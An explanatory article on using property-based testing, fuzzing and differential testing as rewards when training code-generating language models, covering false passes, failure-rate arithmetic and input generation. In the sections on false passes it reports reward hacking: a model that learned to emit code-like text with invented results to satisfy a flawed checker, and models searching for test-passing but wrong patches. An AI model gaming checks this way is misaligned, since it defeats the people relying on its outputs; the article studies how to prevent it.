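# Property-based testing, fuzzing and differential testing as rewards for generated code

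## What does a code reward check, and what do fixed tests miss?

Property-based testing, fuzzing and differential testing check a program on large numbers of machine-generated inputs. Software engineers devised them to find bugs in code that people wrote. They have become relevant to language models because models learn much of their programming by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic check scores the attempt, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. The check is usually a short, fixed list of tests, which a wrong program can pass.

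### One training step

A training step begins with a prompt, such as an English description of a function to write. The model answers it several times, with some randomness so that the answers differ, and each attempt is called a *rollout*. A *harness*, the code that feeds inputs to a program and collects its outputs, then runs every program, and each program's outcome becomes a single number, the *reward*. Training then updates the model so that programs with a high reward become more likely and the others less likely.

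*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi et al., 2026) recommends that, wherever tests exist, the reward come mainly from running the program. The alternatives are to score the program by its textual similarity to a known solution or with a learned preference model. Both can easily be wrong, because a correct program may look nothing like the known solution and a plausible-looking one may not work.

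*Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) gives the standard execution reward as a formula. Take a program $C$ and a list of $m$ stored pairs, each with an input $I_j$ and the right output $O_j$. Then

$$R(C) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{Exec}(C, I_j) = O_j \text{ for every } j = 1, \dots, m \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

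where $\mathrm{Exec}(C, I_j)$ is what $C$ outputs on $I_j$. A program that passes nine tests out of ten earns as little as one that passes none. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, object that this makes rewards sparse and give partial credit per test, though they also find that simply adding up the credits favours progress on easy tests over progress on hard ones.

The update compares rollouts with each other. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common training algorithm, each rollout gets an *advantage*, which Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, write as

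$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G) + \epsilon}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $G$ is the number of rollouts for the prompt, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose two of eight programs pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. The formula uses only the rewards, so if one of the two passing programs is wrong, it still gets the same +1.73 as the other.

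### A quicksort that passes its test

Here is a wrong program of that kind, adapted from an introductory example in *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well models write property-based tests. Quicksort picks one element of a list as the pivot, sorts the smaller and the larger elements separately, and joins the pieces.

```python
def quicksort(items):
    if len(items) == 0:
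        return []
    pivot, rest = items[0], items[1:]
    smaller = [v for v in rest if v < pivot]
    larger = [v for v in rest if v > pivot]
    return quicksort(smaller) + [pivot] + quicksort(larger)
```

On the test input `[3, 1, 2]`, the function correctly returns `[1, 2, 3]`, and the reward is 1. But it drops any other element equal to the pivot, because that element is neither smaller nor larger, so on `[2, 3, 2]` it returns `[2, 3]`. Adding more stored tests helps only if at least one of them contains a repeated value.

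Real test lists are often about this short. MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, has 3.1 tests per task on average. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, sampled solutions from a small model, kept those that passed the MBPP tests, and ran them on the roughly 105 additional tests per task that the EvalPlus project generated. Of these solutions, 15.3% failed the additional tests.

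### Where inputs come from and what decides correctness

A check on generated inputs replaces the stored list with an *input generator* $G$, which is code that produces inputs, usually at random and within stated constraints. The stored answers give way to an *oracle* $V$, which is whatever decides whether an output is right. With $n$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from the generator, the reward becomes

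$$R_G(C) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } V(x_i, \mathrm{Exec}(C, x_i)) = \text{pass for every } i = 1, \dots, n \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The fixed test list is a special case in which the generator replays the same $m$ inputs and the oracle looks up the answers. If the inputs are random, the reward is random too, so a wrong program can fail at one training step and pass at the next.

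For sorting, the oracle can be a pair of *properties*, statements that must hold for every valid input: the output is in order, and it contains the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. Checking a property on many generated inputs is *property-based testing*. Neither property requires knowing the right answer beforehand, but both are needed. The faulty quicksort always returns an ordered list, so it would pass every test that checked only the order, and a program that returned its input unchanged would pass every test that checked only the elements. Together the properties allow exactly one output for any list of integers, so the faulty quicksort fails as soon as the generator draws a duplicate. But a generator that drew five integers at random from a range of a billion would almost never produce a duplicate, so the tests would almost always miss the bug even with a perfect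 oracle.

Suppose the generator draws `[7, -2, 7, 0, 4]`. The program returns `[-2, 0, 4, 7]`, which is missing a 7, so the check fails. Testing tools then usually *shrink* the input, automatically searching for a simpler one that still fails. Deleting the −2 leaves `[7, 7, 0, 4]`, which also fails, so the tool keeps the deletion. It removes the 0 and the 4 in the same way. Deleting one of the 7s leaves `[7]`, which passes, so the tool puts the 7 back. Replacing both 7s with the simplest integer gives `[0, 0]`, and nothing smaller fails. A programmer who sees `[0, 0]` turn into `[0]` can probably tell that the program drops duplicates. Shrinking is optional for the reward itself, because the long and short inputs both get a reward of zero, but it helps when a person or a model has to read the failure and repair the program.

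### The oracle problem

Sorting is a convenient case because two short properties determine the correct output. A computer can produce a million inputs for almost any program in seconds, but a tester also needs a source for the correct outputs. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines this difficulty as telling desired behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour on a given input. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates it with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. If the function returns "false" for 1900, the tester has to know from some other source that century years are not leap years unless they are divisible by 400. Anyone can look up that rule, but for most real programs nobody has the correct outputs in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work.

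Random inputs make it harder to know the correct output. A person who writes a test by hand tends to choose an input whose answer is obvious. McKeeman (1998) points out in *Differential Testing for Software* that with a random input, the tester may have to follow the same tedious steps as the computer. The available workarounds all use something less than the full answer. A property usually constrains the output without determining it, though sorting is an exception. *Differential testing* runs two programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs, so it needs a *reference program* that the tester takes as correct. McKeeman notes that a crash "is never the right answer", so testing for crashes needs almost no oracle (a way to tell whether an output is correct).

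Mughal and Bilal suggest asking of any oracle what one would cite to defend its verdict. Two assertions can be worded identically even though one comes from a written specification and the other from a model's guess about what the code should do. The same question applies to stored answers. If someone produced them by running an existing program, they inherit that program's bugs.

The methods in this field differ mainly in how they make the two choices:

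| Method | Where the inputs come from | What decides correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | A stored list | The stored answer to each input |
| Property-based testing | Random draws from an input generator | A property |
| Differential testing | Usually random generation | Agreement with a reference program |
| Coverage-guided fuzzing | Mutations of earlier inputs, keeping those that reach new parts of the program | Usually a crash, or a stop by a sanitizer, which is instrumentation that halts the program on errors such as out-of-bounds memory access |
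| Symbolic execution | A solver, which works out an input for each path through the program | A crash, a property or a reference program |
| Bounded equivalence checking | All inputs up to a limit on size or loop iterations, by proof | Agreement with a reference program |
| Program verification | All inputs, by proof | A formal specification |

The columns are largely independent, so a fuzzer's inputs can be checked against a reference program, and a solver's inputs against a property. The methods in the proof rows don't depend on which inputs happen to be sampled, but they still need an oracle. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards models with a program verifier. The verifier covers the inputs that tests leave out, but it checks the code only against a formal specification of what the program should do.

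Most of these methods are older than language models. McKeeman developed differential testing at the computer maker DIGITAL in the 1990s, by feeding randomly generated C programs to several compilers and looking for disagreements. McKeeman described this as using computer time in place of the human effort of designing and evaluating tests. He also mentions an earlier experiment, similar to fuzzing, in which random noise made a typical C library function crash or hang in 30% of cases. Property-based testing began with *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000), a Haskell module of about 300 lines that tried each property on 100 random inputs by default. When Claessen and Hughes deliberately misstated a law about reversing two joined lists, QuickCheck found a counterexample on the first try, using the lists `[2]` and `[-2,1]`. A later library, Hypothesis, made the method popular in Python.

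### False passes and false fails

Every check in the table can err in two directions. A *false pass* is a wrong program that the check accepts, and a *false fail* is a correct program that it rejects. (Papers on training call these false positives and false negatives. McKeeman uses "false positive" for a reported difference that is no bug, which is a false fail.)

Both errors are common in the data that coding models train on. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks from public software projects. In each task, the model must fix a reported issue, and hidden tests decide the reward. They counted an error only if they could reproduce it by running code. They found that 55% of 2,001 tasks had a test that rejected correct fixes. On the tasks they had cleaned, 26.1% of the 1,854 distinct patches that passed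 were wrong. The number of false passes found also depends on how thorough the search is. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had one model search for patches that pass the tests but behave differently from the reference fix. It succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks, and a stronger model succeeded on 57.8%.

A false fail withholds reward from a correct solution. If the tests reject every reasonable solution, all rollouts score zero and the compute is wasted. Zhang and colleagues found tests that reject correct fixes in 74% of the tasks their base model never solved, against 20% of those it sometimes solved, so a task that looks too hard often just has a faulty test. It is arguably worse when only some correct solutions fail, because the update then trains the model toward whatever sets the passing ones apart. One issue in the data-analysis library pandas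 called for a deprecation warning without specifying its wording, but the hidden test required the project's exact sentence. In one group of eight rollouts, every program added the warning. The two that reproduced the sentence were rewarded and four others failed on the wording alone, so the update trained the model to guess the wording.

A false pass reinforces a mistake, and the harm seems to depend more on the kind of error than on how common it is. Let $\rho^+$ be the probability that a wrong program earns the reward and $\rho^-$ the probability that a correct one does not. Gupta and Joshi explain that random errors multiply the learning signal by $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. A check that accepts 30% of wrong programs and rejects 20% of correct ones therefore leaves half the signal. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reports that noise mostly slows learning when $J > 0$, but that when $J \le 0$, more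 compute does not help and the model may get worse. For the same $J$, false passes tended to do more harm than false fails.

However, errors in tests are repeatable rather than random, since the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built repeatable errors into an otherwise perfect checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the model changed its format and its accuracy eventually caught up. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write code-like text with invented results, and its true accuracy fell to nearly zero. A low initial rate of false passes gave no protection, because the model learned to produce more of them.

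It is less clear whether ordinary weak tests do the same. Zhang trained three small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on MBPP, using either the original tests or the additional ones. With the original tests, in 12–14% of the groups that contained a passing program, every pass was a false pass, so the positive part of the update reinforced only wrong programs. Yet after 400 steps, the main model trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower on held-out tasks than its counterpart trained on the additional tests. The wrong programs were mostly mistakes that the models already made before this training, and training did not make them more frequent. These results are reassuring, but Zhang claims them only for small models and short runs.

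The SWE-Gym results suggest that false fails are the more urgent problem in that collection, at least for a 9-billion-parameter model. Training on audited tasks raised scores on two held-out benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 points compared with training on the original tasks. Adding tests that caught a quarter of the false passes made no detectable difference, but the benchmarks' own tests also accept some incorrect code, so they could hardly have detected an improvement.

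Generated inputs mainly help catch false passes, but they can also cause false fails. In Zhang's MBPP study, an audit confirmed a real bug in only about 48% of the rewarded programs that the additional tests rejected. The other rejections had causes including faulty tests and inputs that violated a *precondition*, a condition an input must meet for the program to be required to answer correctly. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), generated tests for one hard problem cut the false-pass rate from 20.28% to 3.00%, but they also cut the share of correct solutions accepted from 100% to 80.52%. On another problem, the generated tests caught a false pass, but their inputs were so demanding that most correct solutions timed out.

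## How many random inputs does it take to expose a wrong program?

The number of inputs needed depends on the input generator as much as on the program. Suppose the faulty quicksort, which drops repeated elements, is tested on random lists of five integers. If the integers lie between 1 and 10, about 70% of the lists contain a repeat, so one or two tests will probably expose the bug. With a range of 1,000, about 1% of the lists contain a repeat, and with a range of 10,000, about 0.1%. With a range of a billion, only about one list in a hundred million does, and the harness would need about 300 million lists for a 95% chance of generating one with a repeat.

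### The failure rate

The *failure rate* $f$ of a wrong program is the probability that one input drawn from the generator exposes it. A single input misses the bug with probability $1-f$. If the inputs are independent, all $n$ of them miss it with probability $(1-f)^n$, so

$$P(\text{exposed within } n \text{ inputs}) = 1-(1-f)^n.$$

| Failure rate | Exposed within 20 inputs | Within 200 | Within 2,000 | Inputs needed for 95% |
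|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 88% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 18% | 87% | over 99.99% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2% | 18% | 86% | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 29,956 |

Exposing a bug that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many inputs. A check with 200 inputs will almost always catch a bug that shows up on one input in ten, but will rarely catch one that shows up on one in ten thousand. If a wrong program gives the right answer on every input the generator can produce, more inputs from that generator won't expose it. This can happen, for instance, when the program always returns the same constant.

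### What a clean run rules out

In practice nobody knows $f$, and the harness only observes that a program passed $n$ inputs. The formula can still show which failure rates would make such a clean run unlikely. Setting its probability to 5% gives $(1-f)^n = 0.05$, or $n \ln(1-f) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $f$, $\ln(1-f)$ is close to $-f$, so

$$f \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the *rule of three*, 200 random inputs without a failure rule out failure rates above about 1.5% with 95% confidence, but the program could still fail on one input in a hundred.

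The rule assumes that the inputs are independent draws from one unchanging distribution and that the oracle catches every wrong output, and it applies only to that distribution. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) points out that the rate at which a fuzzer hits a bug reflects the tool's randomness rather than how people use the software. The faulty quicksort could correctly sort thousands of lists of large random integers and then fail on most lists of people's ages.

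The 95% means that a program with a failure rate above $3/n$ would pass less than 5% of the time. The proportion of passing programs with a failure rate below $3/n$ can differ from 95%, because it also depends on which programs the model writes.

### What selection does to the programs that pass

Suppose 30% of a model's rollouts are correct, 35% have a failure rate of 0.5 and 35% have a failure rate of 0.001. The harness tests each on 200 inputs. Every correct program passes, and practically none of the programs with the common fault do. A program with the rare fault passes with probability $0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$. Among the programs that pass, the wrong share is

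$$\frac{0.35 \times 0.82}{0.30 + 0.35 \times 0.82} \approx 0.49.$$

So the check rejects almost all of one half of the wrong programs, but about 49% of the programs it accepts are still wrong. With 20 inputs, that share would have been 53%, so the next 180 inputs lowered it by only about four percentage points. Getting it below 5% would take about 3,100 inputs.

Sampling more programs doesn't help either. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the common practice of drawing solutions until one passes the tests. The probability that the accepted solution is wrong, which would be 49% here, is the same however many attempts this takes. They found that the best number of attempts was often below 10 when accepting a wrong program carries a penalty.

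Weaker models also had more false passes on MBPP and on HumanEval, a similar set of exercises. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found the same link between lower accuracy and more false passes on versions with more tests and on contest problems. The example gives one reason to expect this. If only 15% of the rollouts were correct and the other 85% were split equally between the two faults, 70% of the passing programs would be wrong. False passes also tend to be concentrated in particular tasks. In a 50-problem slice of training data, *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* found at least four problems with false-pass rates above 5% before adding generated tests.

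Training repeats this selection. Suppose, as a rough simplification, that after each round the model reproduces the mix of programs that passed. After one round, its share of correct programs rises from 30% to 51%, but the share with the rare fault also rises, from 35% to 49%.

The reward also gives the model little reason to fix a rare fault. With 200 inputs, a program that fails on a fraction $f$ of inputs has an expected reward of $(1-f)^{200}$, which is 0.13 for $f = 0.01$, 0.82 for $f = 0.001$ and 0.98 for $f = 0.0001$. Fixing a fault with $f = 0.0001$ therefore adds only 0.02. If the extra code for the rare case breaks the program 5% of the time, the model gets a higher reward on average by leaving it out.

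This is an argument from arithmetic, and I know of no experiment that isolates the effect.

In Zhang's runs on MBPP, false passes did not become more frequent over 400 steps, so the drift is not inevitable for small models.

### Fresh inputs or one reused set

In the crude model, it also matters whether the harness draws new inputs for each program. If it draws 200 new inputs each time, every round removes 18% of the programs with the rare fault, and their share falls from 49% after the first round to 44% after the second and 14% after the tenth. If it reuses one set of 200 inputs, there is an 18% chance that the set exposes the fault, which then disappears in the first round. Otherwise no rollout ever loses reward for the fault, and 54% of the model's programs have it from the first round on.

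Reusing inputs within a group of rollouts reduces noise in the reward, though. Suppose eight rollouts share the rare fault but differ in how they are written, and each gets its own 200 inputs. In about 80% of such groups, at least one fails while others pass, and the update then favours whichever coding styles happened to pass. Running all eight on the same inputs removes this noise. Drawing a new set for each group at each training step seems to combine the advantages of both approaches.

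A fixed test set can also leak. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) removed training problems whose only public test already appeared in the question, because a model can pass such a test without solving the problem.

### How quickly random tests find planted bugs

The best evidence on real test suites comes from *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, 2025). Ravi and Coblenz collected 426 Python programs that use the Hypothesis library and ran mutation tests for 40 projects. Mutation testing means planting small bugs in code to create faulty versions, called *mutants*, and counting how many the tests catch. On average, a property-based test caught about 50 times as many mutants as a unit test. Of the mutants that the property-based tests caught, 76% turned up within the first 20 random inputs.

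The factor of 50 is a comparison per test. It does not measure bugs found per second of computing, because one property-based test runs the program many times.

The 76% leaves out every mutant that the tests never found, so it doesn't show that 20 inputs are enough either. Suppose half of all mutants have a failure rate of 0.5 and the other half have a failure rate of one in a million. A run of 1,000 inputs would find nearly all of the first half and almost none of the second. Nearly all the mutants it found would have turned up within the first 20 inputs, but about half of all mutants would have survived the full run.

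Planted bugs may also be easier to find than a model's own mistakes. The most effective tests in the study included those that looked for exceptions and checked types, which suggests that many mutants failed in obvious ways. A model already trained against tests probably makes fewer such mistakes, and those that remain may be more like the rarely triggered bugs in PBT-Bench.

Keles, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Etna*, measured how much the generator matters. Etna is a platform that pairs hand-planted bugs with properties they violate and runs different generators on each pair. Each pair is a task, which a generator solves if it finds the bug within 60 seconds in every trial (usually ten). In Haskell, the researchers compared a generator derived automatically from the data types with one written by hand to produce only valid inputs. Across four sets of programs, the handwritten generator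 solved every task, while the automatic one solved 124 and failed on 43.

The number of inputs needed to expose a bug varies a lot between runs, even with the same generator. For certain bugs, the handwritten generator sometimes needed fewer than 100 inputs and sometimes more than 10,000. Much of this could be chance. With a constant failure rate of 0.001 per input, one run in ten finds the bug within about 105 inputs, and one in ten needs more than 2,300. The number of inputs needed in a single run is therefore a poor basis for estimating a bug's failure rate.

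Larger inputs do not always help either. Keles and colleagues tested operations on binary search trees of 3 to 30 nodes. These trees keep smaller keys to the left of each node and larger keys to the right. One bug appeared only when two separately drawn keys were equal. The range of keys grew with the tree, so equal keys were about ten times less likely in a tree ten times larger. Another bug, in merging two trees, took roughly the same number of inputs to expose at every tree size.

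Some tools avoid randomness by enumerating inputs in a fixed order, but the order affects how quickly they find bugs. SmallCheck, one such tool for Haskell, solved 17 more tasks when it enumerated trees after a property's other inputs instead of before them. It solved some of these in only a few milliseconds, after running out of time with the original order.

### Estimating the risk that remains

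The rule of three uses only the number of clean tests. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, proposed also using what the program did during those tests. The idea comes from ecology. A biologist who keeps finding species that have appeared only once in the catch should expect more unknown species. Similarly, a tester whose inputs keep reaching new code should expect more unknown behaviour, possibly including bugs.

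If $s$ species appear exactly once in $n$ observations, the probability that the next observation is a new species is about $s/n$. This standard estimate comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on German naval codes during the Second World War. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* tests it on simulated code keys. After 2,000 messages, 802 keys had appeared exactly once, so the estimated probability of a new key was 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a key that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

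If a run has found no bugs, applying the formula directly to bugs fails because the estimate is zero. Böhme therefore counts program behaviours, such as the path an input takes through the code. An input that triggers an undiscovered bug also counts as new behaviour, so the chance of new behaviour is an upper bound on the chance of a new bug.

This bound can be very loose because one input may reach hundreds of new pieces of code at once, and the simple formula counts each piece separately. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, instead count the inputs that reached something no other input reached. In one 24-hour run on the font library FreeType, the simple count was 425 and theirs was 59. When they ran the same number of inputs again, 58 reached new code, one fewer than they had estimated.

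The estimate was much less accurate for bugs. On four programs with real bugs, its relative error was still about 40 to 350, compared with about 120 to 3,600 for the simple formula. With independent inputs and a reliable oracle, the rule of three can give a far tighter bound. In the FreeType run, it would give $3/n$, compared with $59/n$ from the estimate. The estimate is more useful for deciding whether a run is still reaching new code and worth continuing.

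Both methods need care when the fuzzer learns from earlier inputs, because its inputs are then no longer independent. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for independent inputs substantially underestimate the risk for such fuzzers. The chance of finding a particular bug grows as the fuzzer adapts, so a tester who trusts the estimate stops too early.

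A more basic problem with generated code is that a bug may not affect which lines run. The faulty quicksort runs the same lines whether or not a list contains duplicates. Line coverage stops growing after a few lists, so the program appears to have no behaviour left to discover, although the bug is still there.

### When random tests come with a guarantee

For some restricted kinds of program, we can prove a lower bound on the failure rate. The simplest case is a program that computes a polynomial. Two different polynomials in one variable, of degree at most $d$, can agree on at most $d$ values, because their difference has at most $d$ roots. The *Schwartz–Zippel lemma* extends this to several variables. If the inputs are drawn uniformly and independently from a set of $S$ numbers, two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ agree on a random input with probability at most $d/S$.

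Suppose a program should compute $(x+y)^2$ but returns $x^2+y^2$. The difference is $2xy$, which has degree 2. The test harness does all arithmetic modulo the prime 101 and draws $x$ and $y$ at random from the 101 possible remainders. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma bounds the probability that a test misses the error at $2/101$, or 1.98%. The exact probability is 1.97%, because a test misses the error only when $x$ or $y$ is zero. The probability that three independent tests all miss it is less than 1 in 100,000.

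*Freivalds' algorithm* uses a similar idea to check matrix multiplication. To test whether $C = AB$, it draws a vector $r$ of random zeros and ones and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. If $C$ is wrong, then $AB - C$ has a nonzero entry in some column $j$. For any fixed choice of the other entries of $r$, at most one of the two values of $r_j$ can make $A(Br)$ equal $Cr$. Each test therefore catches a wrong $C$ at least half the time, and 20 independent tests all miss it less than once in a million. For $m \times m$ matrices, a test takes on the order of $m^2$ operations, whereas the usual way of multiplying them takes on the order of $m^3$.

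*Mirage* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to tensor programs, the array computations inside neural networks. It searches for faster versions of a program and checks that each one still computes the same function by running it and the original on random integers modulo two primes, which also avoids rounding errors. The programs may contain division and operations that are linear in each input, such as matrix multiplication, with at most one exponentiation on any path from input to output.

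For such programs, Wu and colleagues prove that equivalent versions always pass and that a wrong version fails each test with probability at least roughly $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of terms in the formula for the difference between the two outputs. With $k = 10$, about 140 tests reduce the chance of a false pass to one in a million. The guarantee covers only the mathematical function, so a version that passes could still lose accuracy in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

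The guarantee no longer holds once a program can contain an arbitrary `if` statement. Such a program can be wrong on a single input out of a billion, whereas an incorrect polynomial is wrong on almost every input. Mirage can rely on its theorem because it builds every candidate from a fixed list of operations. A language model can write any program, so a harness could only offer the same guarantee if it first rejected every program outside the class the theorem covers.

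## How are valid and revealing test inputs generated?

Most random data makes poor test input, because it either breaks the rules of the task or exercises only the program's most ordinary behaviour. For example, binary search finds a value by repeatedly halving a list, with the precondition that the list is sorted. Ten distinct numbers in random order are sorted with probability $1/10!$, or about 1 in 3.6 million. A harness that drew random lists of ten and discarded the unsorted ones would need about 726 million draws to get 200 valid inputs.

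Discarding invalid lists also skews the remaining ones toward short lengths. If the generated lists' lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 10, about 92% of those that remain have at most two elements, and fewer than 1 in 250 have five or more.

Building sorted lists directly takes much less computation. The generator can draw ten numbers and sort them, or start from one number and keep adding random steps. The two methods expose different bugs because sorting numbers from a large range gives almost no duplicates, while adding steps that can be zero gives many. The generator also has to choose a value to search for. A random value from a large range is almost never in the list, so a program that always answered "not found" would pass nearly every test. A better generator takes the value from the list about half the time.

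### What an invalid input does to a reward

Suppose the harness ignores the precondition that the list must be sorted and tests a search for 3 in `[3, 1, 2]`. A reference program that uses binary search compares 3 with the middle element, 1, moves right and reports that 3 is missing. A candidate that scans from the start finds 3 at position 0. Both programs are correct on every sorted list, and the task never specified what to do with an unsorted one, but a harness that compares outputs fails the candidate. Training on such a reward teaches the model to copy the reference program's arbitrary behavior on invalid inputs.

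CodeContests, a widely used collection of programming-contest problems, got most of its tests by randomly altering existing ones. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) checked all 1.18 million of these tests against the constraints in the problem statements and found that only 67.1% were valid. It also ran real contest submissions on 10,166 of the problems. On more than 4,000 of them, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. The two main causes were invalid inputs and problems with several right answers, for which the dataset stored only one.

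Invalid inputs can also make a test suite look stronger than it is, because they make wrong programs fail too. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) removed the remaining invalid inputs from a later version of the dataset, and the share of wrong submissions its tests caught fell only slightly, from 82.18% to 82.08%.

### Typed random values and boundary cases

The simplest generators work from data types. For an integer they draw a number from a range, and for a list they draw a length and then each element. Uniform draws rarely reach the ends of a range, where many bugs are. If a size can be anything from 1 to 100,000, size 1 comes up on average once in 100,000 inputs. Testers therefore reserve some draws for boundary values, such as zero, the largest allowed number and the empty list. If one draw in ten picks evenly among five boundary values, each appears in 2% of inputs, and 149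 inputs give a 95% chance of including a particular one.

Inputs can satisfy every type and range constraint and still reveal little about a program. The paper on *Themis*, a test-generation system (Ye, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2026), includes an example generator for a contest problem about eating candies. Each box holds 1 to 50 candies, each box eaten must hold strictly more than the last, and the program must print the shortest time needed to eat at least $k$ candies, or −1 if this is impossible. For ordinary cases, the generator draws $k$ uniformly from 1 to 2,000, the range the problem allows. Strictly increasing amounts can add up to at most $1 + 2 + \dots + 50 = 1{,}275$. For at least 36% of the draws, the answer is therefore −1 whatever the boxes contain, and a program that always printed −1 would pass those tests.

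### Mutating known inputs

Another approach starts from inputs that are known to be good and changes them slightly. EvalPlus, which Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, applied to the 164 exercises of HumanEval, set the pattern for much later work:

1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and some existing inputs, and writes about 30 new *seed* inputs for each task.
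2. A mutator picks an input from the pool and changes it according to its type. An integer goes up or down by 1. A list loses, repeats or gains an item, or one of its items changes by the rule for that item's type. The mutator also reuses values that it has seen in other inputs.
3. Assertions such as `n > 0` check the preconditions. Inputs that pass join the pool, so later mutations can build on them. Liu and colleagues wrote these assertions by hand for 83 of the tasks.
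4. The harness runs the candidate and the reference solution on the resulting inputs, up to about 1,000 per task, and compares the outputs.

One HumanEval task is to return the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT wrote a solution that sorted them correctly but then converted the result to a set, which does not keep the order. Small integers usually come out of a Python set in increasing order, so the solution passed the original tests, including one with `[4, 3, 2, 8]` and `[3, 2, 4]`. A single mutation of that input can expose the bug. If the mutator copies the 8 from the first list into the second, the right answer is `[2, 3, 4, 8]`, but the standard Python interpreter puts the 8 first.

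With the extra inputs, GPT-4's score on HumanEval fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and two open models that had seemed no better than ChatGPT outscored ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues also found faults in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions, including one that rejected 31 December 1999 as an invalid date because of a missing pair of brackets.

An algorithm reduced the full suite from an average of 764 tests per task to about 16. It treats each test as covering a set of requirements, such as the wrong programs the test catches, and repeatedly picks the test that covers the most requirements still uncovered. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on the smaller suite. Choosing tests only to reach the same branches of the code let most of the wrong programs pass again, raising GPT-4's score to 86.0%.

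These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured 83.7% on the same extended tests for an open model with only 7 billion parameters, before training it further. But current models still lose points when a newer benchmark's tests are extended. *VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) increased the average number of valid tests per task from 5.9 to 370 in Verina, a set of tasks in which models write programs, formal specifications and proofs in the language Lean. GPT-5.5's score for code fell from 96.83% to 86.24% as a result.

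VeriScale uses the EvalPlus method but checks preconditions more strictly, which is possible because every Verina task has a formal precondition. For example, one task converts a list of binary digits to a number, and its precondition is that every digit is 0 or 1. Lean evaluates this precondition as false for a candidate input such as `[1, 2, 1]`. If Lean cannot evaluate a precondition directly, it searches for counterexamples to the precondition and to its negation, and VeriScale discards any input that remains undecided. Invalid inputs are still useful because a model-written specification should reject them.

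Bai and colleagues shortened the suite by having a model write deliberately wrong programs and keeping the tests that caught the most of them. For a sorting task, `[0, -1, -2, -3, -4]` caught six of seven wrong programs. The seventh reversed its input, which happens to sort this list. The shortened suite has about 52 valid tests per task, and the models' scores on it were close to their scores on the full suite.

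Mutation mostly generates inputs similar to its seeds. When VeriScale does not reuse a known value, it changes an integer by adding or multiplying it by a number between −2 and 2, and it adds only items between −5 and 5 to integer lists. This small range makes duplicates common, so VeriScale would probably catch the faulty quicksort quickly. It is much less likely to generate a list of 100,000 items that makes a slow program time out.

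### Grammars for structured text

Randomly changing characters in a program or a web address nearly always breaks its syntax. A grammar avoids this by describing how to build valid text. A small grammar for arithmetic could have one rule:

```
Expr → Number | Expr + Expr | ( Expr )
```

The generator starts with `Expr` and keeps replacing each `Expr` with one of the alternatives until no `Expr` is left. It might go from `Expr` to `Expr + Expr`, then to `Number + Expr` and `Number + ( Expr )`, and end with `7 + (2)`. If it picks the three alternatives equally often, each replacement leaves one new `Expr` on average, so some expressions grow enormous. Generators therefore set a length limit, after which they prefer alternatives that finish the expression. According to *Sample-Free Learning of Input Grammars for Comprehensive Software Fuzzing*, this method produces thousands to millions of inputs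 per minute because it doesn't run the program under test.

Someone still has to supply the grammar, or a tool has to learn it. The method in *Sample-Free Learning of Input Grammars for Comprehensive Software Fuzzing* (2018) derives a grammar from the program alone. Other tools learn one from sample inputs and miss whatever the samples lack. *Active Learning of Input Grammars* (2017) points out that a grammar learned from samples with only positive integers will never produce a negative one. *Inputs from Hell* (2018) addresses the related problem of common constructions crowding out rare ones. It counts how often each alternative in the grammar occurs in ordinary inputs, then inverts the probabilities so that the generator favours what the samples seldom contain.

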